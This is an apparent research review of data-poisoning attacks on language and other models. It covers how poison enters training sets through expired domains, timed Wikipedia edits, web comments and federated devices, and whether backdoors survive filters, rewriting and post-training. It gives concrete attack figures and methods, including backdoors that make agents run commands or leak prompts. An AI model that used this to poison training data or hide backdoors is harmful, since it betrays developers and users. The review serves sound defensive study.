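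A trigger must also appear in the text the model later receives. A rare string is easy to learn but unlikely to occur unless the attacker can edit the prompt. The date in *SilentCall* and the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem because they can appear without the attacker doing anything.

Such triggers are designed to be plausible, but they give the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates. A date trigger activates it for every user at once, which makes discovery more likely.

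#### Code as training text and code as output

A language model learns from a program as text, so a poisoned program need not run to have an effect, unless the developer compiles or tests code before training on it. A trigger made of unusual spacing would also vanish if the developer reformatted all code in the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attack on software that identifies programmers by their style. The attack avoids layout features, such as spaces and tabs, because they are trivial to change.

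A poisoned model's output often has to meet a stricter standard than the poisoned data does. Any gibberish will do for an attack meant to produce gibberish, but an agent that gets one character of a command wrong may do nothing harmful. This may be one reason Hu and colleagues' backdoor was harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write insecure programs has to teach it to write code that works and passes a casual review. Hillel and colleagues used votes to teach models insecure programming habits, so this is possible for at least some simple flaws.

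### Which attacks researchers have carried out with real objects

In a complete laboratory demonstration, the attacker makes real objects, the victim's own software converts them into model inputs, the trained model misbehaves, and any object containing the trigger still works. Experiments on text come closest to this, because researchers have trained models from scratch on actual documents and tested them with actual prompts. For malware, how close experiments come depends on the type of file and detector.

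| Type of data | What researchers built | What they simulated or did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whole documents and the models trained on them | Collection from the web |
| Agent commands | Poisoned text and agents that ran the command | Collection from the web |
| Photographs | Pictures of people wearing the trigger | An outsider's access to such pictures |
| Windows programs, raw bytes | Poisoned programs, checked by antivirus engines | A company's own collection and update process |
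| Windows programs, computed features | Edited programs in a sandbox (Severi and colleagues) and triggered ransomware (Shapira and colleagues) | Large-scale poisoning, which used lists of features |
| PDFs | Edited files with features extracted afterwards | Whether the files still worked |
| Android apps | Code pieces for triggers, and 160 apps that antivirus engines mislabelled | Targeted poisoning with finished apps, which Lan and colleagues replaced with lists of features |

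Testing attacks only on feature vectors is most common for detectors that compute features from files. Attacks on these detectors can also lose the most effectiveness when carried out with real files. In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training set themselves.

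## How poisoned data could enter real training sets

Poisoned data can affect a model only if someone collects it for training. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied only this step in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They measured how much of ten public image datasets a stranger could control, and found that controlling 0.01 per cent of a dataset often cost less than $60 a year. By contrast, other researchers studying models trained on people's phones concluded that attackers could realistically control far fewer devices than most published attacks assume. There are very few confirmed cases of poisoned training outside the laboratory, which could mean either that attacks are rare or that they go unnoticed.

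### Web addresses that change hands

Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, maintainers of large image datasets often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. By then, an address may return something else. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

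An attacker can take over web addresses by renting expired domains. A domain is a website's name, which its owner rents for a limited period. If the owner stops paying, anyone can rent the name and decide what every address under it returns.

The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets twice, in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are slow and expensive to buy. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table shows a selection, and its last column is calculated from the sizes and shares.

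| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000, at least | Images that buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
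| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |

An attacker can buy a larger share of an older dataset because more of its domains have expired, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are therefore easier to poison. But $1,000 buys hundreds of times as many images in the large recent datasets as in the older FaceScrub, so the recent datasets are more exposed to attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples.

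The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domain. To count them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the images they controlled, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

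#### Using captions the attacker can't change

Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the index. Carlini and Terzis's earlier attack on image-and-caption models had relied on false captions. Because a buyer can't change the captions, Carlini and colleagues chose ones that already had the wording they wanted.

They picked ten object names, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of pictures hosted on cheap expired domains. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of the pictures captioned with each name with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on this copy gave the unrelated picture the chosen name in six of the ten cases. In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset marks as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on a model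 of this kind, then misclassified about nine of the ten.

Each of these attacks altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. All twenty used the same number of images and shared a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show how many images an attacker needs. It also shows that checking captions when the dataset is built offers no protection, because the captions are true then and become false only when the images change.

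#### What a fingerprint costs

The remedy is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. The maintainer publishes a hash of every image, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a check to the download tool that had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

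The check stops split-view poisoning completely but discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Websites resize, crop and recompress their images, and each change produces a new hash. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design images to fool it. The maintainers of LAION-400M therefore made the check optional, and the three datasets from 2023 were released without hashes, although the paper was already public.

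The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They have the better argument about real exposure, because checks don't protect a dataset unless they are used. But the objection does imply that a developer willing to lose more than half of the images can prevent this attack today by checking hashes. Hashes can't help if a page was already malicious when the maintainer indexed it.

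### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia text made up over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5 per cent of The Pile, a large public text corpus. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. About half of the edits they reverse are gone within five minutes.

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on the complete copies it provides. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. An edit that is present when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a few minutes later. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use earlier copies to estimate when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way *frontrunning poisoning*.

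The researchers calculated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour, on average, of when the program copies the page. An edit made too early may be reversed before the page is copied, although about 32 per cent of reversals in 18 months of edit records took more than an hour. An edit made too late misses the copy. Using assumptions unfavourable to the attacker for both risks, the researchers estimate that at least 6.5 per cent of timed edits would end up in the copy. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, mainly because copying a smaller encyclopaedia takes less time and is more predictable. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

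The researchers calculated these figures from records because they thought it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. If 6.5 per cent of malicious edits end up in a copy of English Wikipedia, getting 250 poisoned articles into one copy would take about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, and rate limits and account bans would probably stop most of them. An attacker could do better by choosing articles that few people watch, or by repeating an edit each time someone removes it.

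The records also cover only edits that someone eventually reversed. They omit plausible falsehoods that nobody notices, which an attacker could insert at any time.

Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for most of the day. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit, so this would protect about 90 per cent of articles. It could instead hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which would cut the share of surviving vandalism from about 50 to 10 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness before publication. The paper reports no change to the copying procedure.

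### Text from the open web

An attacker needs neither trick to poison much of the text used to train language models. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers draw on, has no trusted original to compare with and no editors who remove bad pages. Anyone can publish a page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites, which would make the attack harder, but they leave the details to future work.

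Access varies by subject, though. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted false medical information into The Pile and found that even a small amount produced models whose answers could endanger patients. They added the text themselves, so the experiment tests the text's effect but not whether an attacker could get it into a training set.

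Their supplementary data show that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from two collections of biomedical papers and abstracts, PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts. An outsider can't edit these the way they can edit Wikipedia, and would have to get a false paper published. Topics such as depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often, while the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. If an attacker has to outnumber honest statements on a topic, a little-known drug should be a much easier target than high blood pressure.

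### How many phones an attacker could control

In federated learning, the attacker needs to control devices instead of web pages. A central server sends the current model to some devices, each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. Google has used this to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition.

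Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared the conditions in published attacks with those in such products. The strongest attacks assumed that up to 25 per cent of participants were malicious. Gboard had about a billion installations, so this would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider two much smaller figures realistic:

- Up to 0.1 per cent of devices, if the attacker only feeds false data to the training software on each device. For Gboard that is a million phones.
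- Up to 0.01 per cent, or 100,000 phones, if the attacker breaks into the device and writes the update directly.

Phones cost about $25 each, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million and 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could rent or build a network of hacked phones instead, but would have to hide it from security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with that much control over people's phones could earn money more directly, by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

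They then attacked three models at the realistic rates, using a server that simply averages the updates. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | False updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

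The paper calls even this unprotected system "highly robust", which the middle column supports but the last column doesn't. Two of the three losses in the last column are larger than a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82, which the same paper elsewhere describes as significant for a commercial service.

At the lower rate, with 50 devices in each round, a compromised device takes part in only about one round in 200. It can still do this much damage because a plain average doesn't limit any single contribution, as in the classifier based on class means, where one extreme point was enough. *Norm-bounding* limits each contribution by shrinking any update whose overall size exceeds a threshold. With simple defences like this one, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1 per cent of devices compromised. Limiting how much data each device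 may contribute also worked well against false data. But according to the paper, the products in use at the time relied on the plain average.

Federated learning among banks or hospitals has at most about a hundred participants. False data had no effect in experiments on this setting, and the researchers think contracts and professionally maintained software make direct manipulation unlikely.

The figures of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent come from surveys of the field and discussions with experts rather than from a count of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew a real system but also had an interest in its reputation. Their argument also depends on the service keeping out fake accounts and on no insider helping the attacker. Their experiments covered only indiscriminate attacks, and a share of poison too small to reduce accuracy might still be enough to plant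 a backdoor, as in language model training.

### What happened in the known cases

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. If a chatbot repeats a false claim and cites the page it came from, the page was in the chatbot's input, but the model's parameters may not have changed. To show that the page poisoned the model's training, researchers would need to find that the model repeats the claim with search turned off and that a similar model trained without the page answers correctly.

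Few of the cases usually cited as poisoning come with such evidence.

Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is the best candidate for a case of real-world data poisoning, because it was meant to learn from its conversations and its behaviour changed within a day. The role of training is uncertain, though, because some of Tay's offensive messages only repeated phrases that users had told it to say.

The antisemitic manipulation of Google's image search affected live results. Whether any model trained on those pictures and captions is unknown.

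Two campaigns from 2026 openly aim to spoil training data. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to hide links to an endless supply of faulty code where crawlers will find them (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. It is not known how many sites joined or whether any developer trained on the code. Since the group wants to damage models in general, Kearns and Li's result suggests that its faulty code would have to make up a substantial share of the code in a training set, so a few hundred participating sites would probably achieve little.

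The other campaign is a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers, whose members post invented stories in the style of personal experience. AdNews, in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), reports that such groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo to state in an AI-written summary that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Because this was a live search result, it is evidence that the posts can mislead software that reads them during a search. The headline's claim about damaged AI systems goes well beyond that evidence.

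The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Chatbots have repeated these claims and cited the network's pages, which suggests that they found the pages through search. The network publishes so much that crawlers have very likely collected some of it, but it is unknown whether this has changed what any model says without search.

### What practitioners report

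Attacks inside companies rarely reach the press, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed people who build and run AI systems. Of 139 respondents, 24 said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. When asked for details, two described poisoning and three described evasion. Most described other incidents, such as a data breach or stolen computing time, or gave too little information to judge.

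One of these two wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other described clearly how a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. These employees fit the threat model of an attacker who supplies only labels, but their sabotage involved none of the calculation that research on label-flip attacks assumes.

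A third respondent described an accident with similar effects. Because a filter was badly configured, one family of malware became so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. A company that sees only the drop in performance may have trouble telling such a fault from an attack.

Among 51 respondents who explained why poisoning mattered little to them, the most common reason, given 14 times, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. One collected data only from its own clinical studies. Others doubted that anyone would have a motive (8) or relied on people who check the data (5). Among those who did worry, one used AI for security purposes and another shared data among many users. Most research papers assume an outside attacker, which fits some of these companies well, but at others only an insider or a supplier could poison the data.

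Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and several people declined because they felt they knew too little about the subject. The sample may therefore overstate awareness of attacks, and we can't infer an industry-wide rate from two cases in 139. Only seven participants named poisoning when asked about their most pressing concerns, before the survey mentioned any particular attack. Ordinary computer security came up 35 times.

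### Rare or undetected?

In slides for a talk on the dataset study, Carlini (2023) observes that there have been about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks. He attributes this to researchers studying how much harm an attack could do, but seldom whether anyone could carry it out.

Attackers may also have better options than poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues' point about stolen passwords applies beyond phones, because poisoning is slow, the attacker can't be sure that the victim will use the data, and the payoff comes only once the model is in use. Many companies also keep their data where outsiders can't reach it. It is therefore plausible that poisoning for profit is rare.

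The usual accuracy tests miss backdoors. An indiscriminate attack can also go unnoticed if it lowers accuracy by only a few points, because the company training the model doesn't know how accurate it would otherwise have been. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most lacked the tools to detect attacks on their machine-learning systems or respond to them. The publicly known cases come mostly from people who wanted attention or made no effort to hide, whereas someone who plans to use a backdoor later has good reason to keep it secret.

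The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations. There would be two reports of poisoning if 2 of the 139 respondents' organisations had suffered it and both had noticed, or if 14 had suffered it and one in seven had noticed.

Searching the data itself doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack. Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images, checking every domain that hosted more than ten of the dataset's images. They found one, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A sizable attack on CC-3M through domains that changed owners is therefore unlikely to have happened before the search.

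The same search of LAION-400M is weaker evidence. By August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed, across 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They could easily have missed an attacker with 1,000 images on a few smaller domains. Nobody had saved the original images, so the researchers could compare the changed ones only with numerical summaries of the originals.

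## Whether poison survives filtering and later training

After a crawler collects a poisoned page, developers extract the text, delete duplicates, and discard pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language. They pretrain a model on the rest, then post-train it into a chatbot. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by training on preferences and often further reinforcement learning. Filters can delete the poisoned text before the model trains on it, but later training can only change what the model has already learned from it.

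### The first test from pretraining to chatbot

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison a language model's pretraining data and test whether the effect lasted through clean post-training. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors during fine-tuning. The best known is the "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that safety training did not remove the backdoor.

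Zhang's team trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which the attacker wrote 0.1 per cent. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on clean conversations meant to make them helpful and harmless. The team tried four attacks:

- *Gibberish after a trigger.* This survived post-training, and some models produced gibberish for every triggered prompt.
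- *Repeating the prompt after a trigger*, which could expose confidential instructions. This also survived. Models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.
- *A false belief or a preference for one product*, without a trigger. The finished chatbots still leaned towards the attacker's choice.
- *Answering harmful requests after a trigger.* The finished chatbots gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

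The gibberish attack survived post-training even at a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens, though Zhang and colleagues count any measurable effect as survival.

The fourth attack's failure is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't measure its success before post-training. Clean training may have removed the behaviour, or the models may never have acquired it. The trigger often made the chatbots incoherent, so they had learned something from the poison, but the researchers suspect that the models were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently.

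They consider a rate of 0.1 per cent practical because Wikipedia supplied 4.3 per cent of their corpus, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that 6.5 per cent of well-timed edits would reach a copy of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives almost 0.3 per cent of the corpus, but an attacker would have to try to edit all of Wikipedia to reach that rate. Wikipedia's share also varies between corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that Wikipedia supplies 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer corpus.

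### A backdoor that appeared only after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues' agents, which run an attacker's command when a trigger appears, went through a longer clean pipeline: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks that a program could check.

The researchers wrote two kinds of poison. The first imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The second was ordinary technical prose, such as forum answers and change logs, with statements that the command belongs with the trigger. The table shows the share of tasks in which the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent.

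| Trigger | Form of the poison | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | Prose | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File paths | Conversations | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Prose | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Conversations | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor. DPO and reinforcement learning had little effect on it. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks almost never had a malicious command to penalise, because the agents produced one in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when there was no trigger.

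Hu's team suggests that poisoned conversations teach the model a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while poisoned prose teaches it a supposed fact that clean data never contradicts. This is plausible, but the two designs also differed in other ways. The prose came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, and none of the conversations used the developer's chat format. The format mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since the chat-style poison of Zhang and colleagues had the same mismatch and still reliably produced gibberish.

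### A backdoor that clean preference training suppressed

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. They fine-tuned four published models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. To poison an example, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2 per cent) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. The backdoors they tested almost never worked after clean preference training, whether with DPO or with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. With the smallest model, DPO reduced the success rate to zero even when 4 per cent of the refusals were poisoned.

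| | Hu and colleagues | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned stage | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Amount of poison | About 500,000 documents | Up to 180 examples |
| Backdoor behaviour | Running a command | Answering harmful requests |
| Model size (parameters) | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | 1.7, 4 and 8 billion |
| Clean preference data | Conversations about harmful requests | Conversations about harmful requests |
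| Success measure | Any of 32 attempts | Share of 250 prompts answered |

Model size can't explain the difference. Both studies include models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with the same Qwen3 design, although Hu's team trained theirs from scratch.

Part of the gap comes from how the two teams count success. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 10.5 per cent of tasks over 32 attempts, but in only 1.8 per cent of single attempts. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent did so in 0.4 per cent of single attempts. On a test of 250 prompts with one answer each, both single-attempt rates would look close to zero. The file-path backdoor worked much more often, in 50.9 and 10.9 per cent of single attempts.

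The difference in what the two backdoors do probably explains most of the remaining gap. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, in which people chose the less harmful of two answers. Training on this data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted, but it teaches almost nothing about shell commands. The 2024 experiment fits this explanation. Its four attacks had the same poisoning rate and clean post-training, and the only one that failed was the one the safety data opposed. This is limited evidence, though, because the models may never have learned the failed attack's behaviour.

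The amount of poison and the training stage at which it was added could also matter. Hu's team used thousands of times as many poisoned examples as Sanderson's team and spread them over the whole of pretraining. Sanderson's team ran clean DPO with a learning rate five times as high and batches one eighth the size, so their DPO could change the model more. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant both backdoors in one model at the same stage and then apply preference training to that model.

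### Combining poison from two stages

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it. The earlier score model, *s* = *a* + *v*·*t*, shows how this could happen. Suppose *a*, the general tendency to misbehave, is −10, and poisoned fine-tuning has raised *v*, the trigger's effect, to 12. With the trigger, *s* is 2, which is positive, so the backdoor works.

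If clean preference data lowers *a* to −15 and doesn't change v, s falls to −3 and the backdoor stops working. An attacker who also poisons the preference data then needs to raise v by only a little more than 3, compared with 15 if the fine-tuning had been clean.

The experiments are consistent with this. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning 1.5 per cent of the DPO pairs gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent, while poisoning 1 per cent of the pairs and 0.5 per cent of the earlier refusals gave 100 per cent. The researchers describe splitting the poison this way as a better use of the same budget. But the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5 per cent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the two attacks didn't use the same number of poisoned examples. The later stage also mattered more, as poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals and 0.5 per cent of the pairs gave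 a success rate of only 60.8 per cent.

With PPO, neither kind of poison worked alone. Flipping 5 per cent of the preferences used to train the reward model had almost no effect on models with clean fine-tuning, but it kept the backdoor active in larger models that had acquired one in fine-tuning. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the attacker can't supply harmful answers for the reward model to reward, but a model with a backdoor produces them itself. The attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even when 10 per cent of the preferences were flipped.

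However, a dormant backdoor doesn't always return. With a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, the backdoor largely stayed suppressed. A backdoor planted during DPO survived better.

Developers can avoid some of this risk in the last stage of training by using a program to check whether answers are correct, as in the shell tasks that Hu's team used. That stage then needs no human preferences that an attacker could falsify, but it doesn't remove a backdoor planted earlier.

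### Does later training work better on larger models?

The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. The command backdoor grew stronger with model size, and the effect lasted through all the clean stages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that a planted preference between two companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, grew weaker with size. It tested models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, poisoned with questions and answers that favoured one company.

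At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model's preference for the attacker's company rose by 18.6 percentage points before fine-tuning, and 7.4 points remained afterwards. The largest model's preference rose by 19.0 points, and 2.6 remained. When the poison had no markers such as "Q:" and "A:", the largest model kept no measurable preference after fine-tuning. The experiment used 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

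Zhang and colleagues had found that similar preferences survived fine-tuning and DPO in models up to 7 billion parameters. Model size alone doesn't determine whether poison survives, and it is unclear which result applies more widely because the two teams used different corpora, clean fine-tuning data and test questions.

Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data can also weaken a backdoor before post-training starts. Poison early in a long training run may therefore have less effect than the same poison near the end.

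### What filters do to comments on web pages

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much poison reaches a training set by simulating an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers replaced existing comments on about 182,000 Common Crawl pages with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through the public tools used to build Dolma 3. They avoided live websites so they wouldn't harm users.

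| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps | 0.13% |

Deduplication removed nothing further because it compared whole documents, and two pages that carry the same comment usually differ in the rest of their text. Searching for repeated paragraphs might work better against an attacker who posts the same text on many pages.

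The three filters together removed about 94 per cent of the pages that still contained a poisoned comment. They also removed about 93 per cent of the same pages with their original comments, so they were not detecting the poison. The filters score each page as a whole, and a comment of about 38 words rarely changes the result. If the filters remove other web pages at a similar rate, filtering greatly reduces the number of poisoned documents but hardly changes the share of documents that are poisoned.

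At 0.13 per cent, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try about 190,000 random pages. But an attacker can see which pages have comment sections, and by targeting only those would need about 6,300 successful comments, on the same figures. This estimate leaves out spam protection, moderators and sites that require an account, which would all raise the number of attempts.

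The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment, where the documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. If a 38-word comment has about 50 tokens, 250 comments contain 3 per cent as much poisoned text. Gibberish might also fail the language and quality filters more often than fluent questions and answers. The simulation therefore shows that fluent comments can get into a corpus, but it doesn't show that 6,300 of them would plant a backdoor.

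The same method rules out some routes, such as advertisements. These also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but browsers load them separately by running code after the page opens. Common Crawl saves the page without running that code, so their text never enters the corpus.

#### Poison added after the filters

In the comment study's training experiments, the researchers mixed a chosen amount of poison into clean text instead of using the comments that had passed the filters. Zhang and colleagues likewise added poison to Dolma, and Hu and colleagues added it to FineWeb, two corpora that were already filtered. The poisoning rates in these experiments are therefore rates after filtering. An attacker would have to publish more poison to reach them, and some designs might not pass the filters at all.

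Zhang's team expects the false beliefs and repeated prompts to pass most filters because they are written in ordinary English, but thinks filters might catch gibberish and toxic answers. Hu's team makes a similar argument for its prose documents, but neither team tested this. Split-view poisoning avoids the maintainer's checks because the attacker acts after them.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before pretraining. In the comment study, rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to produce gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions. About two thirds of the false claims about companies survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps the text's claims.

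### Rewriting fine-tuning data

Two fine-tuning studies apply defences to already poisoned data and then train models on the result. Their findings appear to conflict on whether rewriting the data works.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite every training example, guided by the most similar examples from a collection of harmless text. Rewriting can break a backdoor by changing the trigger, the harmful answer or both. Halloran and Bhatt tested the method against five known backdoors and against poison that makes a model answer harmful requests without a trigger. The triggerless poison made up 2 per cent of a dataset of 5,000 examples.

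Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, study poison that contains neither a trigger nor a harmful answer. They told a model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday questions briefly. Then they deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed detectable sympathy for it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still named the target far more often when asked for their favourite country or president. The attack builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them.

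The table gives average attack success. The last two columns are calculated from the published results for individual models and targets. The last column covers GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and its first entry comes from a control that deleted a random tenth of the data.

| Treatment of the data | Five trigger backdoors | Harmful answers without a trigger | Hidden preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.6% | 69.1% | 58% |
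| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% | 36% |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% | Not tested |
| Deletion by a model that knows the attack | Not tested | Not tested | 51% |

Plain paraphrasing had more similar effects in the two teams' tests than their papers' conclusions suggest. It reduced the success of the trigger backdoors by 45 per cent and that of the hidden preferences by 39 per cent. Some of the reductions were substantial, although Draganov and colleagues call them marginal. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan in 78 per cent of answers without paraphrasing and in 24 per cent with it. For the United Kingdom, however, the figure rose from 36 to 52 per cent. The team lacked the computing power to repeat each condition enough times to tell whether such a difference is due to chance.

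#### What the rewriting defence leaves behind

Halloran and Bhatt's guided rewriting is better than plain paraphrasing, but a backdoor that works 31 per cent of the time is still dangerous, and on Llama-3.1-8B it worked 44.6 per cent of the time. In the test without triggers, that model answered 2.1 per cent of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 72 per cent after training on the poisoned data, and 33.4 per cent after training on the rewritten data. Part of the remaining increase may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless.

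The paper also proves that guided rewriting is more likely to produce harmless text than rewriting without examples. The theorem only compares the two methods and, unlike a certificate, doesn't limit the damage that the remaining poison can do. It also helps little against hidden preferences, because the text already looks harmless.

Neither team tested its work against the other's. Guided rewriting might weaken the hidden preferences more than paraphrasing does, if the harmless examples make the wording less like the teacher's. It might also fail, because the rewriter may not change answers that already look safe. All five backdoors predate the defence, so the experiments didn't test poison designed to survive rewriting.

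#### Why deletion failed against hidden preferences

In the main tests by Draganov and colleagues, no filter that flags individual examples caught more than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers. Even a language model that was given the target and the method, GPT-5.1-mini, stayed under that limit, partly because the researchers had already used the same model to delete every answer in which it detected sympathy for the target. It was therefore unlikely to find much more. A real attacker can also screen poison with a public model, but a defender could filter with a model that the attacker hasn't used.

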